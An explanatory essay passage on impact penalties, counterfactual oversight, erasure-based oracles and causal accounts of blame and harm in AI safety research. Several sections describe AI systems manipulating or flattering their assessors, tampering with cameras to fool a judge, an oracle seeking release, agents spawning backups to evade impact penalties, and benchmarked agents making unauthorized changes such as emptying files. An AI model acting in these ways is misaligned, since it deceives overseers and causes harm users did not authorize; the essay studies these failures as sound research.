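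This approach is much weaker for smaller harms. If defining a vase takes 1,000 bits, all the goals that are specifically about vases share a weight of roughly 2^−1000. An agent that broke every vase on Earth could still stay on and fill its input with ones, so its penalty would be close to zero. Turner replied that if an impact is objective, the reason for calling it large is probably simple, and it will affect many goals. But vases matter because people like them, and that reason isn't simple. For near-term agents, Turner recommended goals related to their surroundings, such as cleaning and pallet-stacking for a robot on a factory floor. That is sensible advice, but it means people have to choose the goals again.

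Giving simple *states* more weight would again favor the blank world. Suppose each state s in the toy world of a million bits has the weight 2^(−K(s)). The blank state then has about as much weight as all the patternless states combined, up to a factor that depends on the reference machine, because one short instruction prints a million zeros and another prints whatever million digits follow it. An agent that wiped the world beyond recovery could reach only the blank state. Its penalty would be nearly the maximum with equal weights, but substantially lower with simplicity weights, because the one state it could still reach has so much weight.

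### Language-model agents

Later work has borrowed parts of these methods. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline and averages the losses over several value functions, ignoring gains. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adapts Turner's penalty to language-model agents. It replaces attainable values with the scores that several overseers, such as smaller models, give to an action and to a cautious default.

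Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses attainable utility in a design for agents that let people correct them and shut them down. The agent has five utilities in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing its task. The fourth is the negative of

(1/k) Σ |E_b[u_i] − E_b′[u_i]|

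where u_1 to u_k are auxiliary utilities, b is the agent's belief about the state of the world before it acts, and b′ is its belief afterwards. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a violation of the low-impact term, so designers don't have to find a μ that balances the two. Nayebi proves that in a game with a single round, an optimal agent always waits for the person's decision and leaves the low-impact penalty at zero.

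In that game, Nayebi defines doing nothing as leaving the world exactly as it is. This definition is harmless when nothing else changes the world. In a changing world, it would work like a starting-state baseline that resets at every step, and would give the agent a reason to keep the sushi from the hungry person.

Tests of side effects in today's agents mostly don't use a default world. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorized. A program then replayed the changes the model made and flagged any that weren't on the list, such as canceling a whole series of meetings when the user had asked to cancel one. Models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. The rate for individual models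 ranged from 5.5% to 25.9%.

Ambiguous requests account for much of this. When two emails fitted the user's description, the models were supposed to ask which one the user meant, but in 38.8% of such runs they acted without asking. Those tasks also inflate the 12.8% figure, because they have no goal to meet and so count as successes automatically. Without them, the figure is 4.1%. Similarly, none of the model variants trained in *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) learned to ask when a contact was ambiguous.

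*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested newer coding agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. In one task, the user asks the agent to append one file to another, without appending the same text twice if the script is run again. The agent meets this condition by emptying the second file. Across 150 tasks, the agents did what the user asked 95.1% of the time, but did so without the harm in question only 37.0% of the time. Chen and colleagues kept only tasks on which an earlier agent had already done the harm, so these figures don't estimate how often agents cause harm in ordinary use, but they do show that better models still cause the same kinds of harm.

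Relative reachability might not penalize emptying the file. If the agent can tell where the appended text begins, it can rebuild the file from the merged one, and without discounting, the measure doesn't penalize reversible changes. The benchmark detects the damage because it includes a check written for that task. A general measure of impact was supposed to make such task-specific checks unnecessary.

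## Judgement by an overseer the agent has not influenced

Anyone who opened the emptied file would not need a formula for impact to notice the damage. Designers could therefore score an agent by what people think of its work. But a capable agent can also influence those opinions by leaving out bad news, or by flattering or frightening the people who assess it. Any of these may be easier than doing the job well.

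Counterfactual oversight scores an agent by the judgement people would have given if the agent had not influenced them, which removes the reward for persuasion. Suppose an AI plans a bypass for a town, and the council approves the plan after the AI's presentation. Without the presentation, the council might have read the bare plan and rejected it, heard the same case from a human engineer and approved it, or never held a meeting. The AI's score depends on which of these worlds the designers mean.

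*Indirect decision theory*, an essay on Arbital, defines the utility of a world as how good the writer would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection. An AI should then take the action a that maximizes expected utility given do(a). The essay states that it has not yet explained how to interpret "do(a)". A goal of this kind contains two counterfactuals, one about what would happen if the AI took the action and one about what a person would think of the result.

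### Replacing the person with a program

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to specify such a goal precisely. "Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's term for telling an AI how to find out what is valuable instead of telling it what is valuable. In the proposal, a person sits in a box while a computer records everything that goes in and comes out. The simplest program that fits this record stands in for the person. The designers define a hypothetical input that describes a favorable environment to the program, with powerful resources and plenty of time to think. The program's eventual output determines the AI's goal. The AI doesn't have to run the program, but it must reason about what the output would be.

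If x_1, …, x_n are the recorded inputs and y_1, …, y_n the outputs, the definition has two steps:

1. Let p be the shortest program that outputs y_i when it has the inputs up to x_i, for every i.
2. The person's judgement on a new input x* is p(x*).

The first step uses program length to select the counterfactual. Every program that fits the record reproduces what the person did say, but these programs can give completely different replies to x*. The definition takes the shortest program's reply as what the person would have said.

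The shortest program may be a poor model of the person. Any program that fits the record has to contain a correction wherever its predictions fail. Suppose that a faithful model of the person is a trillion bits longer than a crude model of how people write, but needs ten fewer bits of corrections for each reply. The faithful model becomes the shorter program only after a hundred billion replies. Someone who gave one reply a second for 80 years would produce about 2.5 billion. Recording more than typed replies, such as brain activity, would help.

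Critics worried that minds are fragile, so a slightly wrong model of a person might behave nothing like them. In *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano replies that fragility makes a person easier to specify, because a wrong model soon makes bad predictions, and observations then rule it out. This is a good answer for mistakes that show up in the record, but the hypothetical environment is unlike anything recorded. A model could predict the person's ordinary replies well and still be wrong about how they would behave with centuries to think.

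A different failure comes from programs that model too much. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* lists four kinds of program that could predict what someone types. The first simulates the person and their surroundings, the second simulates the whole Earth, the third simulates the whole universe from its beginning, and the fourth simulates another universe whose inhabitants simulate ours and may tamper with the result. Mark Xu thinks the third kind may be the shortest, because the universe probably had a simpler start than the Earth.

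Any of the first three will do for predicting the next word. A simulation of the whole universe can be useless for a hypothetical input. The recorded inputs were events in the universe, so the program can reproduce every output without reading its input. Given x*, it would print whatever the person actually typed next.

Designers could prevent this by choosing the recorded inputs with coin tosses. A program that ignored a million random digits of input would have to contain them, which would make it much longer than a program that read them. But the record still wouldn't determine how the program uses its input. One program might place x* on the screen in the box and run the simulation from there, which is an intervention. Another might search for a possible history in which x* appeared on the screen without intervention, which is conditioning. In the second program's world, somebody had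 a reason to send that message, and the person's answer may depend on the reason. Both programs fit the record, and their lengths may be so close that the choice of reference machine determines which is shorter.

QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval") is a later scheme that uses simplicity to select the counterfactual more directly. Leake and Persson set out its mathematics in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*. The scheme starts from a question and an answer that exist as data somewhere in the real world. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* describes one function that splits the world into the question and everything else, and another that puts a different question in place of the original. A similar pair handles the answer. Many functions could do this, so the scheme gives more weight to simple ones. According to the sketch, most of them would probably return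 garbage in other worlds, and the hope is that the ones that work will outweigh the noise.

However, the functions that fail may not all produce random noise. A file usually exists in several places, such as a disk, a computer's memory and a backup. A simple function might replace a copy that nobody opens, so the person would still answer the original question. The known question and answer can't rule this function out, because replacing any copy with the original question changes nothing.

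### Christiano's later views

Christiano described his 2012 proposal as the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he did not claim it was an adequate solution. He later worried that an AI might be able to acquire power without being able to reason about such an abstract definition. In *What is paul-boxing?* he writes that other ideas have mostly superseded the model built from a person's recorded behavior, and that "realistically the box part was never necessary". He would use a rough description of people only to tell the AI that it should do what people want and ask them when the time comes.

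Christiano also came to see simplicity as a source of wrong answers. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* considers an AI that answers people's questions about the world. The intended method translates the AI's own model of the world into human concepts, and the translation may be quite complicated. A different method predicts what a person would believe after seeing the same observations, which needs only the person's prior beliefs and a model of how the world produces the observations. Christiano fears that training will find the second method.

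The two methods give different answers when the observations are misleading. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that plans by predicting what cameras will show. Some plans tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is happening. A judge who watched that footage would approve of the plan, even if the AI had never communicated with the judge. Counterfactual oversight therefore has to prevent the AI from influencing the evidence as well as the judge.

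### Answers that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a design in which the counterfactual actually happens from time to time, so nobody has to define it. The design is for an oracle, an AI whose only actions are answers to questions. As a worst case, the paper assumes that at least one possible answer would lead to the oracle's release, and that release would earn it the maximum reward.

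After the oracle answers, a random event decides what happens next. Usually the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. On rare occasions there is an "erasure", which means that nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits for the outcome and scores the answer's accuracy. The reward is

R = I_E S(F, o)

where F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle expects the highest score if o is its honest estimate of F. One such rule is −(F − o)².

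The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer o, so it earns nothing by persuading a reader to release it. Its best answer is E(F|E), the expected value of F given an erasure. Since nobody reads o in that case, o can't affect F.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated this with a small neural network that predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the prediction, company i earns 26 − i. If people see it, the profit is 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earns 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. An oracle rewarded for accurate public predictions could predict 10.5, which would then come true. The counterfactual oracle learns to predict 6. During training, its error fell to zero for erased answers but not for public ones. The experiment shows that the reward works as intended for simple forecasts, but it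 doesn't test resistance to manipulation, since the network had no way to escape.

*Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* applies similar randomization to ordinary machine learning. After the system acts, people label a random sample of its cases, and the system learns from those labels. If the system can't predict which cases they will pick, the cases it learns from can't differ noticeably from the rest. Christiano thinks most systems don't need this much caution, but he finds it reassuring that such a strong guarantee is fairly easy to get.

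With randomization, designers don't need a similarity measure to choose the unread world closest to ours, because unread worlds really occur and chance picks them. As with the noisy wire, the random event carries no information about anything else, so conditioning on it gives the same result as intervening. Erasure also provides feedback, which the default world of an impact penalty does not. If an oracle believed that electricity would stop working after every erasure, the first few erasures would correct that belief.

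### What erasure costs

The oracle rarely gets feedback. If one answer in 1,000 is erased and the oracle needs 5,000 scored answers to learn a subject, people have to ask five million questions. More frequent erasures would speed up learning but waste more answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke also allow one erasure to cover several questions, with their scores added together. Questions that take a long time to score remain a problem. For example, a forecast of a stock price in three months can't be scored until then.

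The questions must also have answers that an automated system can score without anyone reading them. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody actually tests the treatment after an erasure. This restriction matters a great deal for oversight, because people can't judge the AI's plan for the bypass if it has been erased. They can judge an engineer's plan instead, and the oracle can predict their verdict. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) states the underlying condition that the people who produce the correct answers may see the question but not the oracle's output. Randomly choosing which of an AI's proposals people will rate doesn't meet this condition, because a proposal can still influence the person who rates it.

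The world after an erasure also differs from a world without the oracle, because people know they asked a question and got no answer. They may ask a second oracle. If its answers also disappear one time in 1,000, people will almost always read the second answer. The first oracle then predicts a world in which they have read it, so Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid asking the same question again after an erasure.

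The forecasts people do read leave out the effect of reading them. This omission is useful for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when people ask about future risks, they want predictions that will prove false because someone acts on them. The omission is a drawback for the company profits, where every public forecast was too low unless the profit was zero. The paper also proposes a variation that erases answers only in the imagined world the AI uses for planning. People would then lose no answers, but the counterfactual would again depend on somebody's model of what happens when nobody reads the answers.

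Dai rejects Armstrong and O'Rourke's claim that their design is safe. A hostile government or another AI might later gain control of the oracle's training signal, and the oracle might give answers that serve whoever it expects to be in control. An imperfect prediction of a person might behave like a human with non-human values. Training might also produce a system that pursues something other than accuracy on the current question.

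In the discussion below Dai's post, Alex Turner questioned whether the grading system would be safe from the oracle. Dai came to think that training would have to produce "a rather unnatural kind of agent", one that predicts the correct answer while acting as if it couldn't influence that answer. Evan Hubinger suggested that agents that also care about later questions might be simpler, and that training might therefore favor them. Christiano replied that most algorithms in use are known to converge, at least roughly, on rewards within a single episode. His reply is about what the training algorithm optimizes, so it doesn't rule out that the trained system has wider goals, as Hubinger suggested.

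### A juror and a spent conviction

Erasure provides judges who never received the AI's message. When erasure isn't possible, people who have received the message might try to judge as if they hadn't, as courts sometimes ask jurors to do. In *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?*, Stuart Armstrong imagines the trial of RM, who is accused of killing Tybalt. A journalist giving evidence blurts out that RM took part in a street brawl with the Capulet gang. The judge says RM's conviction for the brawl is spent and tells the jury to act as if RM had not been involved. But the jurors have also seen RM's Montague gang tattoo, and they know that every Montague took part in the brawl. Armstrong compares four ways to follow the judge's instruction.

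**Intervention.** The juror cuts the brawl off from its causes and sets it to "false", but keeps everything heard in court. The juror must then explain why the journalist and the judge talked about a brawl. A conspiracy would explain it, and people rarely conspire to frame a guilty man, so the juror acquits, which the judge didn't intend. In Pearl's method, as applied to Nixon's button, everything downstream of the brawl would change too, so the remark would disappear and the juror wouldn't need a conspiracy. A measure that counts altered mechanisms would select this version, which is close to what the judge wanted. The tattoo would still be there, though, and the juror would have to believe that RM is a Montague, that every Montague fought, and that RM did not.

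With conditioning, the juror cuts no causal links, so the tattoo also needs an explanation, perhaps a mad tattooist who works on people in their sleep. Such a strange world might make RM's innocence seem more likely.

These explanations aren't inevitable. Suppose that court records confuse two people in one case in 1,000, and that one defendant in 100,000 is the victim of a conspiracy. If only the remark needs explaining, a mix-up is 100 times more likely, and it has no bearing on whether RM killed Tybalt. The mix-up takes about 10 bits to describe and the conspiracy about 17. But if the tattoo and a video of the brawl each need a separate, equally rare mistake, the three mistakes take 30 bits, so one conspiracy that covers everything is the shortest explanation. The more evidence there is for the brawl, the more likely this reading is to end in a conspiracy.

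**Closest world.** The juror may also change some of the observations, and imagines a trial with no brawl, no gang membership, no tattoo and no remark. This seems to be what the judge meant, but Armstrong notes that it needs a measure of distance between worlds. If distance is measured by program length, the closest world is probably a different one. Suppose each change takes about the same number of bits. The intended world then requires four changes, while a world in which only the brawl is missing and everyone still talks about it requires one. If the designers require every observation to have a cause, three changes are enough: no brawl, no gang membership, and a conspiracy that also arranged the tattoo.

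**Closest model.** The juror might instead be RM's old friend, who watched him plan the brawl for days and then saw it happen. Removing the brawl would then mean removing a large part of the juror's own experience. Armstrong compares this to asking a paleontologist to suppose that the dinosaurs died out 55 million years ago. Most people can suppose this easily, but she can't, because everything she knows about fossils points to about 66 million years. He suggests that an expert should use the model closest to her own in which she isn't an expert. RM's friend would then reason like an ordinary juror with an ordinary defendant.

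The right non-expert model depends on why someone asked. If a television commentator gave the 55-million-year date, the point may be to imagine that the commentator is reliable, and the fossils don't matter. If the point is to imagine that paleontologists are hiding the true date, a paleontologist should set aside what she knows about her colleagues and consider the conspiracy as an outsider would. The supposition about the dinosaurs is the same in both cases, so choosing the shortest change that makes it true gives the same result unless somebody adds the purpose to the input. Minimizing program length also favors crude edits, as usual, since "forget everything about fossils" is a much shorter instruction than a list of what a typical non-expert knows.

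One commenter proposed a more practical method for AI systems: give a separate subagent a list of permitted observations that leaves out the remark. Designers can run a fresh copy of a program that never received the remark, whereas a human juror can't forget it on command. The method doesn't require a measure of distance between worlds. It would work well for a single remark in court, or for an AI's sales pitch to the people who assess it. It would be much harder to apply to the paleontologist, whose belief about the date rests on years of training. Somebody also still has to decide what goes on the list.

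## Causal blame and the default world

When assigning blame, courts often take the default world from the but-for test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without the act. For example, a driver who ran a red light caused a cyclist's broken leg if the leg would not have broken had the driver stopped.

### The backup assassin and the backup AI

The but-for test fails when somebody else would have done the same thing. In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) use the example of an assassin who poisons a drink that a backup assassin would otherwise have poisoned. The victim dies in both worlds, so by this test the assassin didn't cause the death, and neither did the backup, who did nothing. A better measure of similarity between worlds wouldn't help, because the victim would in fact have died anyway.

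Armstrong's two AI systems with a shared task escape a penalty in the same way, because each would take over if the other stopped. In Arbital's version, an agent creates the problem itself by building a backup agent during its first task. The backup hardly counts as a side effect, because the two agents together take the same steps the first would have taken alone. From the second task onward, both agents regard their impact as minimal. Designers could make the agent count the backup's effect on later tasks, but an agent that minimizes its impact across tasks might also try to influence its programmers to give it less impactful tasks.

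Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and what they do, though they call this a patch. Armstrong's post *Utility vs Probability* describes how to make an AI act as if an event had different odds by rescaling the AI's utilities without changing its beliefs. Each of the two AIs could then act as if the other were off, and painting the cars would count in full.

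This default has the opposite weakness, which Armstrong and Levinstein exploit in another example. A laser could deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. One AI, Alice, works out the x-coordinate for aiming the laser, and another, Bob, works out the y-coordinate. Each cares only about worlds in which the other is off. The laser misses in those worlds, so each AI counts its own answer as low-impact, and together they save the Earth. Armstrong and Levinstein want this result, but two agents could also combine individually harmless outputs into something nobody wants. The but-for test would catch that, since neither output would have that effect without the other.

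### Holding the backup still

A definition of causation that Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published in 2005 handles both kinds of case. It counts A as a cause of B if B depends on A once certain other variables have been held at suitable values. For the assassins, let A be 1 if the first assassin poisons the drink, S be 1 if the backup is standing by, B be 1 if the backup poisons the drink, and D be 1 if the victim dies:

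B = (1 − A) × S

D = max(A, B)

In the actual case, A, S and D are 1 and B is 0. If we hold B at 0 and change A to 0, the victim lives, so the poisoning caused the death.

Without a limit on what we may hold fixed, the backup's presence would also count as a cause, because the victim's death depends on it when we set A to 0. The definition therefore adds a check. With the candidate cause left in place, the outcome must still occur under the altered conditions, even if variables on the path from cause to outcome return to their actual values. The backup's presence fails this check because the victim lives when A is 0 and B returns to its actual value of 0.

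In the case of the two AIs, we can remove the first and hold the second to what it actually did, which was to paint half the cars. The other half stay grey, which seems the right measure of the first AI's effect. But a default world can't hold everybody's behavior fixed. If the agent persuades a human crew to paint the cars, and the default world keeps the crew painting, the agent's measured impact is zero. Halpern and Pearl's definition still counts the agent as a cause, because it requires only one permitted set of conditions under which the outcome depends on the agent. But the definition only determines whether the agent caused a given outcome, and doesn't supply the single default world that an impact penalty requires.

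### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the yes or no into a number. If A is a cause of B, its degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of changes needed before B depends on A. If A isn't a cause, the degree is 0. When a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each supporter's vote already decides the result, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. When the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each has a degree of 1/6. In a 1001–0 vote it is 1/501. These aren't shares of a fixed total, since the six winning voters in the close election each get 1.

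The degree of responsibility depends on which changes are allowed. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a degree of 1/2, because they have to stop Billy from throwing to make the result depend on her. We could instead let Billy throw and hold fixed the fact that his rock doesn't hit the bottle. This changes nothing that actually happened, so Suzy's degree is 1. But then, if Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy would have missed an intact bottle, even though his aim is perfect in the story. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a later paper by Halpern, says that Suzy's degree depends on which settings the model allows.

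This detail could matter a great deal for an AI. Suppose designers multiply each harm by the agent's degree of responsibility, and the agent builds 999 idle backups that would each have done the same harm. If every backup has to be disabled separately, k is 999 and the penalty falls to a thousandth of its original size. If the backups may stay idle, as they actually did, k is 0 and the penalty doesn't change. The second rule is safer, even though it can produce odd worlds in which working backups fail to act.

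Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility that an agent should have expected before acting. If ten marksmen shoot a prisoner and nobody knows which one has the only rifle with live bullets, that marksman has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, yet each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. A doctor who couldn't have known about a drug's side effect may likewise be fully responsible for a death but not to blame for it. Chockler and Halpern say their definitions leave out intentions and the alternatives open to the agent, both of which matter for moral judgement.

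### The neighbor who didn't water the flowers

The but-for test can also blame too many people. A homeowner goes on vacation in hot, dry weather, the next-door neighbor doesn't water her flowers, and they die. If H is 1 for hot weather, W is 1 if the neighbor waters, and D is 1 if the flowers die, then

D = H × (1 − W)

The flowers would have lived if the weather had been cool or if the neighbor had watered them. They would also have lived if any other neighbor had watered them, but few people would blame the other neighbors.

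Halpern and Hitchcock use two other stories to show that equations like this one don't contain enough information to settle the matter. In the first, lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match, and either would have been enough to start the fire. Both seem to be causes. In the second, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a cup of coffee, and a bodyguard puts an antidote in it. The victim survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, so the equation is the same as for the fire, with different variable names. Yet most people would deny that the antidote saved the victim.

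Halpern and Hitchcock therefore add a ranking of worlds by normality. "Normal" covers what usually happens, but also what morality, law or an institution's rules require, and how things like hearts and engines are supposed to work. An altered world can show that something was a cause only if it is at least as normal as the actual world. The more normal that world is, the better the cause.

This ranking has a different job from Lewis's ordering by similarity, which determines whether a counterfactual is true. It is true of every neighbor that the flowers would have lived if that neighbor had watered them. Normality determines which of these truths matter for blame. Halpern and Hitchcock use it to represent four views that philosophers hold about omissions:

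| View | How normal is the world where the neighbor waters? | Did the neighbor's omission cause the deaths? |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions are never causes | Less normal than the actual world | No |
| Omissions are always causes | About as normal as a world with cool weather | Yes, as much as the heat did, and so did every other neighbor's |
| Omissions are secondary causes | At least as normal as the actual world, but less normal than one with cool weather | Yes, but less than the heat did |
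| It depends on what the neighbor should have done | At least as normal as the actual world if she had promised to water, for example | Only if she had some such duty |

On the last view, the default is a world where the neighbor kept her promise, whether or not that world is much like ours. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), also by Halpern, applies the same reasoning to doctors. If nobody treats a sick boy, the doctor assigned to him caused him to stay sick, and the other doctors didn't. A do-nothing baseline can't make this distinction. An AI gardener with such a baseline would not be penalized for letting the flowers die, even if watering them was its job.

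Experiments support the idea that norms affect judgements of causation. In one by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, and the receptionist later has none to write down an important message. The department lets assistants take pens but not professors. On a scale from −3 to 3, people gave an average of 2.2 to the claim that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 to the same claim about the assistant. Justin Sytsma and colleagues repeated this on a scale from 1 to 7 and found a smaller difference, 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. When the professor also had permission, the ratings were 3.0 and 3.53 respectively.

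One objection is that causation shouldn't depend on anyone's opinion of what is normal. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the equations are objective once someone has chosen suitable variables, and that picking out "the" cause of a particular event is a more specialized activity, closely tied to responsibility. They add that people can defend and criticize rankings on rational grounds, as a lawyer would have to. That seems right for courts, but an impact penalty was supposed to work without a list of people's duties.

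### Two definitions of harm

Definitions of harm also need a default. In *Counterfactual harm* (2022), Richens, Beard and Thompson have the person asking about harm supply a causal model, a utility function and a default action. Harm then depends on how much better things would have gone under the default action, which needn't be to do nothing. Someone who asks whether a new treatment harmed a patient may well be comparing it with the usual treatment. The paper offers no general method for choosing the default.

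The backup assassin case is a problem for this definition. If the default is that the first assassin does nothing, the victim dies anyway, so the harm is zero. The definition lets the person asking consider only certain causal paths, which could exclude the one through the backup, but then someone has to choose the paths as well as the default.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern start from causation instead in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), and their default is a level of utility. Roughly, an act harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse for them than the default. This helps distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit them. In a standard example, Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs and then keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on a simple counterfactual account Batman harmed him. On the causal account, Batman did no harm if the default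 is Robin's life without the clubs, but he did harm Robin if the default is higher, perhaps because he had promised him the clubs.

Euthanasia is harder for their account, and they accept that reasonable people can disagree about the default in that case. If a patient in constant pain asks to die, death may be no worse than the life the patient would otherwise have, but it is much worse than a healthy life.

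Richens and colleagues object that definitions of harm that compare an act with every possible alternative can give counterintuitive results. Suppose a lifeguard breaks a drowning man's rib while pulling him out, and a different grip would have avoided the break. The rescue harmed him if good health is the default level and every alternative is allowed, but not if the default action is staying on the beach. Fixing one default action seems better here, although the rescue would then also count as harmless if the lifeguard broke the rib out of spite.

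### Surprise and blame

Program length applied only to causal equations can't settle these cases, because renaming the variables in the forest-fire equation gives the antidote equation at a cost of a few bits. Simplicity theory, which the cognitive scientist Jean-Louis Dessalles developed, also uses what an observer knows and expects. It defines the unexpectedness of a situation s as

U(s) = C_W(s) − C_D(s)

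C_W(s) is the number of bits needed to specify how the world would produce s, and C_D(s) is the length of the shortest description of s. A lottery that draws six numbers from 49 has about 14 million possible results, so producing any one of them takes about 24 bits. Describing a typical result also takes about 24 bits, so a typical result isn't surprising. If the draw is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, the description might take only 5 bits, and the unexpectedness is 24 − 5 = 19 bits.

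Sileno, Saillenfest and Dessalles, in *A Computational Model of Moral and Legal Responsibility via Simplicity Theory*, define the contribution of one situation, s_1, to another, s_2, as

C_W(s_2) − C_W(s_2‖s_1)

The second term is the number of bits needed to produce s_2 once s_1 holds. For moral responsibility, the observer calculates this term from what the person should have foreseen. Responsibility also rises with the emotional weight of the outcome and falls if the outcome is remote from the observer or the act was inadvertent.

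In an American case from 1948, two hunters fired carelessly toward their guide and a pellet hit his eye. Nobody could tell which hunter had fired it, and the court held both liable. Suppose such an injury takes 20 bits to produce on an ordinary day and 3 bits once somebody has fired in the guide's direction. Each hunter then scores 17 bits, whoever fired the pellet.

The theory also handles an old puzzle about a desert traveller. One enemy poisons his canteen, another empties it without knowing about the poison, and the traveller dies of thirst. Once the canteen is empty, the poison does nothing to make the death easier to produce, so the poisoner didn't cause it. But he believed that poisoning the canteen would lead directly to a death, so he is morally responsible. Most people would probably agree with both conclusions.

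The first assassin's blame under the theory depends on where the calculation starts. If producing the victim's death takes 30 bits on an ordinary evening and none after the poisoning, the assassin contributes 30 bits. If the starting point already includes a reliable backup, the victim would have died anyway and the assassin contributes nothing. Sileno and colleagues start before either enemy has acted, which gives the answer people want, but their formulas don't require that starting point.

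The flower example raises a different problem. If nobody had agreed to water the flowers, their death in a heatwave takes almost no bits to produce, and the neighbor gets no blame. If she promised to water them and she breaks one promise in 128, their death requires a 7-bit surprise, and she gets 7 bits of responsibility. A neighbor who breaks half her promises gets only 1 bit. Halpern and Hitchcock consider a similar case and suspect that people would see an unreliable neighbor as less of a cause, though she may be just as guilty. An observer could expect the neighbor to keep her promise, whatever her record, but then the duty is an input to the calculation.

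The evidence for simplicity theory as an account of blame is limited. *A computational model of responsibility* (Sileno, 2017) cites experiments with a variant of the trolley problem set in a flooded mine. People blamed an agent more when the outcome was severe, when they were closer to the victims, and when the outcome followed more directly from the act. The theory predicts all this, but many other theories would too. Sileno and colleagues call their results preliminary.

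The theory also predicts some of people's bad judgements. If a driver accidentally kills a famous singer, the public may want to lynch the driver, partly because a famous victim takes so few bits to describe. Sileno and colleagues say an impartial judge has to remove this effect. A designer who wanted fair penalties would have to remove it too.

### Complexity with and without a part

Two other measures come closer to the comparison in an impact penalty, because they compare a system with and without one of its parts. In algorithmic information dynamics, Hector Zenil and colleagues remove or alter one element at a time and score it by how much the system's estimated complexity changes. Complexity can be estimated by cutting the data into small blocks and looking up each block in a table of how often very small programs produce it. Ruffini (2025) warns in *The Algorithmic Regulator* that the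 results depend on the table and on where the cuts fall. Zenil's group has applied the approach to networks of genes, among other systems, but apparently not to questions of blame.

It would probably do badly there. If the two assassins are alike, a description of the scene can include one as a copy of the other, so removing the first changes the complexity very little. Removing a bystander with elaborate tattoos could change it more. In the other story, the flowers still die if the neighbor is removed, whether or not she had promised to water them.

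Ruffini's own measure concerns regulators, such as thermostats. It compares the complexity of a system's output when the regulator is off, meaning that the regulator's own output is zero, with its complexity when the regulator is on:

Δ = K(output with regulator off) − K(output with regulator on)

A thermostat that keeps a room near 20 degrees produces a simple temperature record, so Δ is positive. Let M be the information, in bits, that the regulator shares with the world it regulates. Ruffini proves that any particular world-regulator pair that explains the record has a probability of at most a constant times 2^(M − Δ). He concludes that if Δ is large, the regulator is very unlikely to share little information with the world, so it probably contains a model of that world. He proposes testing this with ordinary file compressors but reports no experiments.

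The conclusion doesn't follow from the bound. A machine might print a million random digits unless someone presses a button, in which case it prints zeros. A regulator that only presses the button produces a Δ of about a million bits. The regulator's program might be 50 bits long, so it can't share more than about 50 bits with anything. Each such machine is very improbable on its own, as the theorem shows, but there is one for every possible string of digits, so their total probability needn't be small.

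Even if Δ were good evidence of a model, it wouldn't track blame. Suppose two thermostats share a room and each takes over if the other fails. Switching one off changes little, so each has a Δ near zero, just as each of Armstrong's two AIs finds almost no impact. The neighbor who fails to water the flowers has a Δ of exactly zero, with or without a promise to water them, because not watering them is the same as being switched off. The poisoner may have a high Δ and so count as a good regulator of his victim's heart, because a living heart produces a complicated trace on a monitor and a stopped one produces a flat line.
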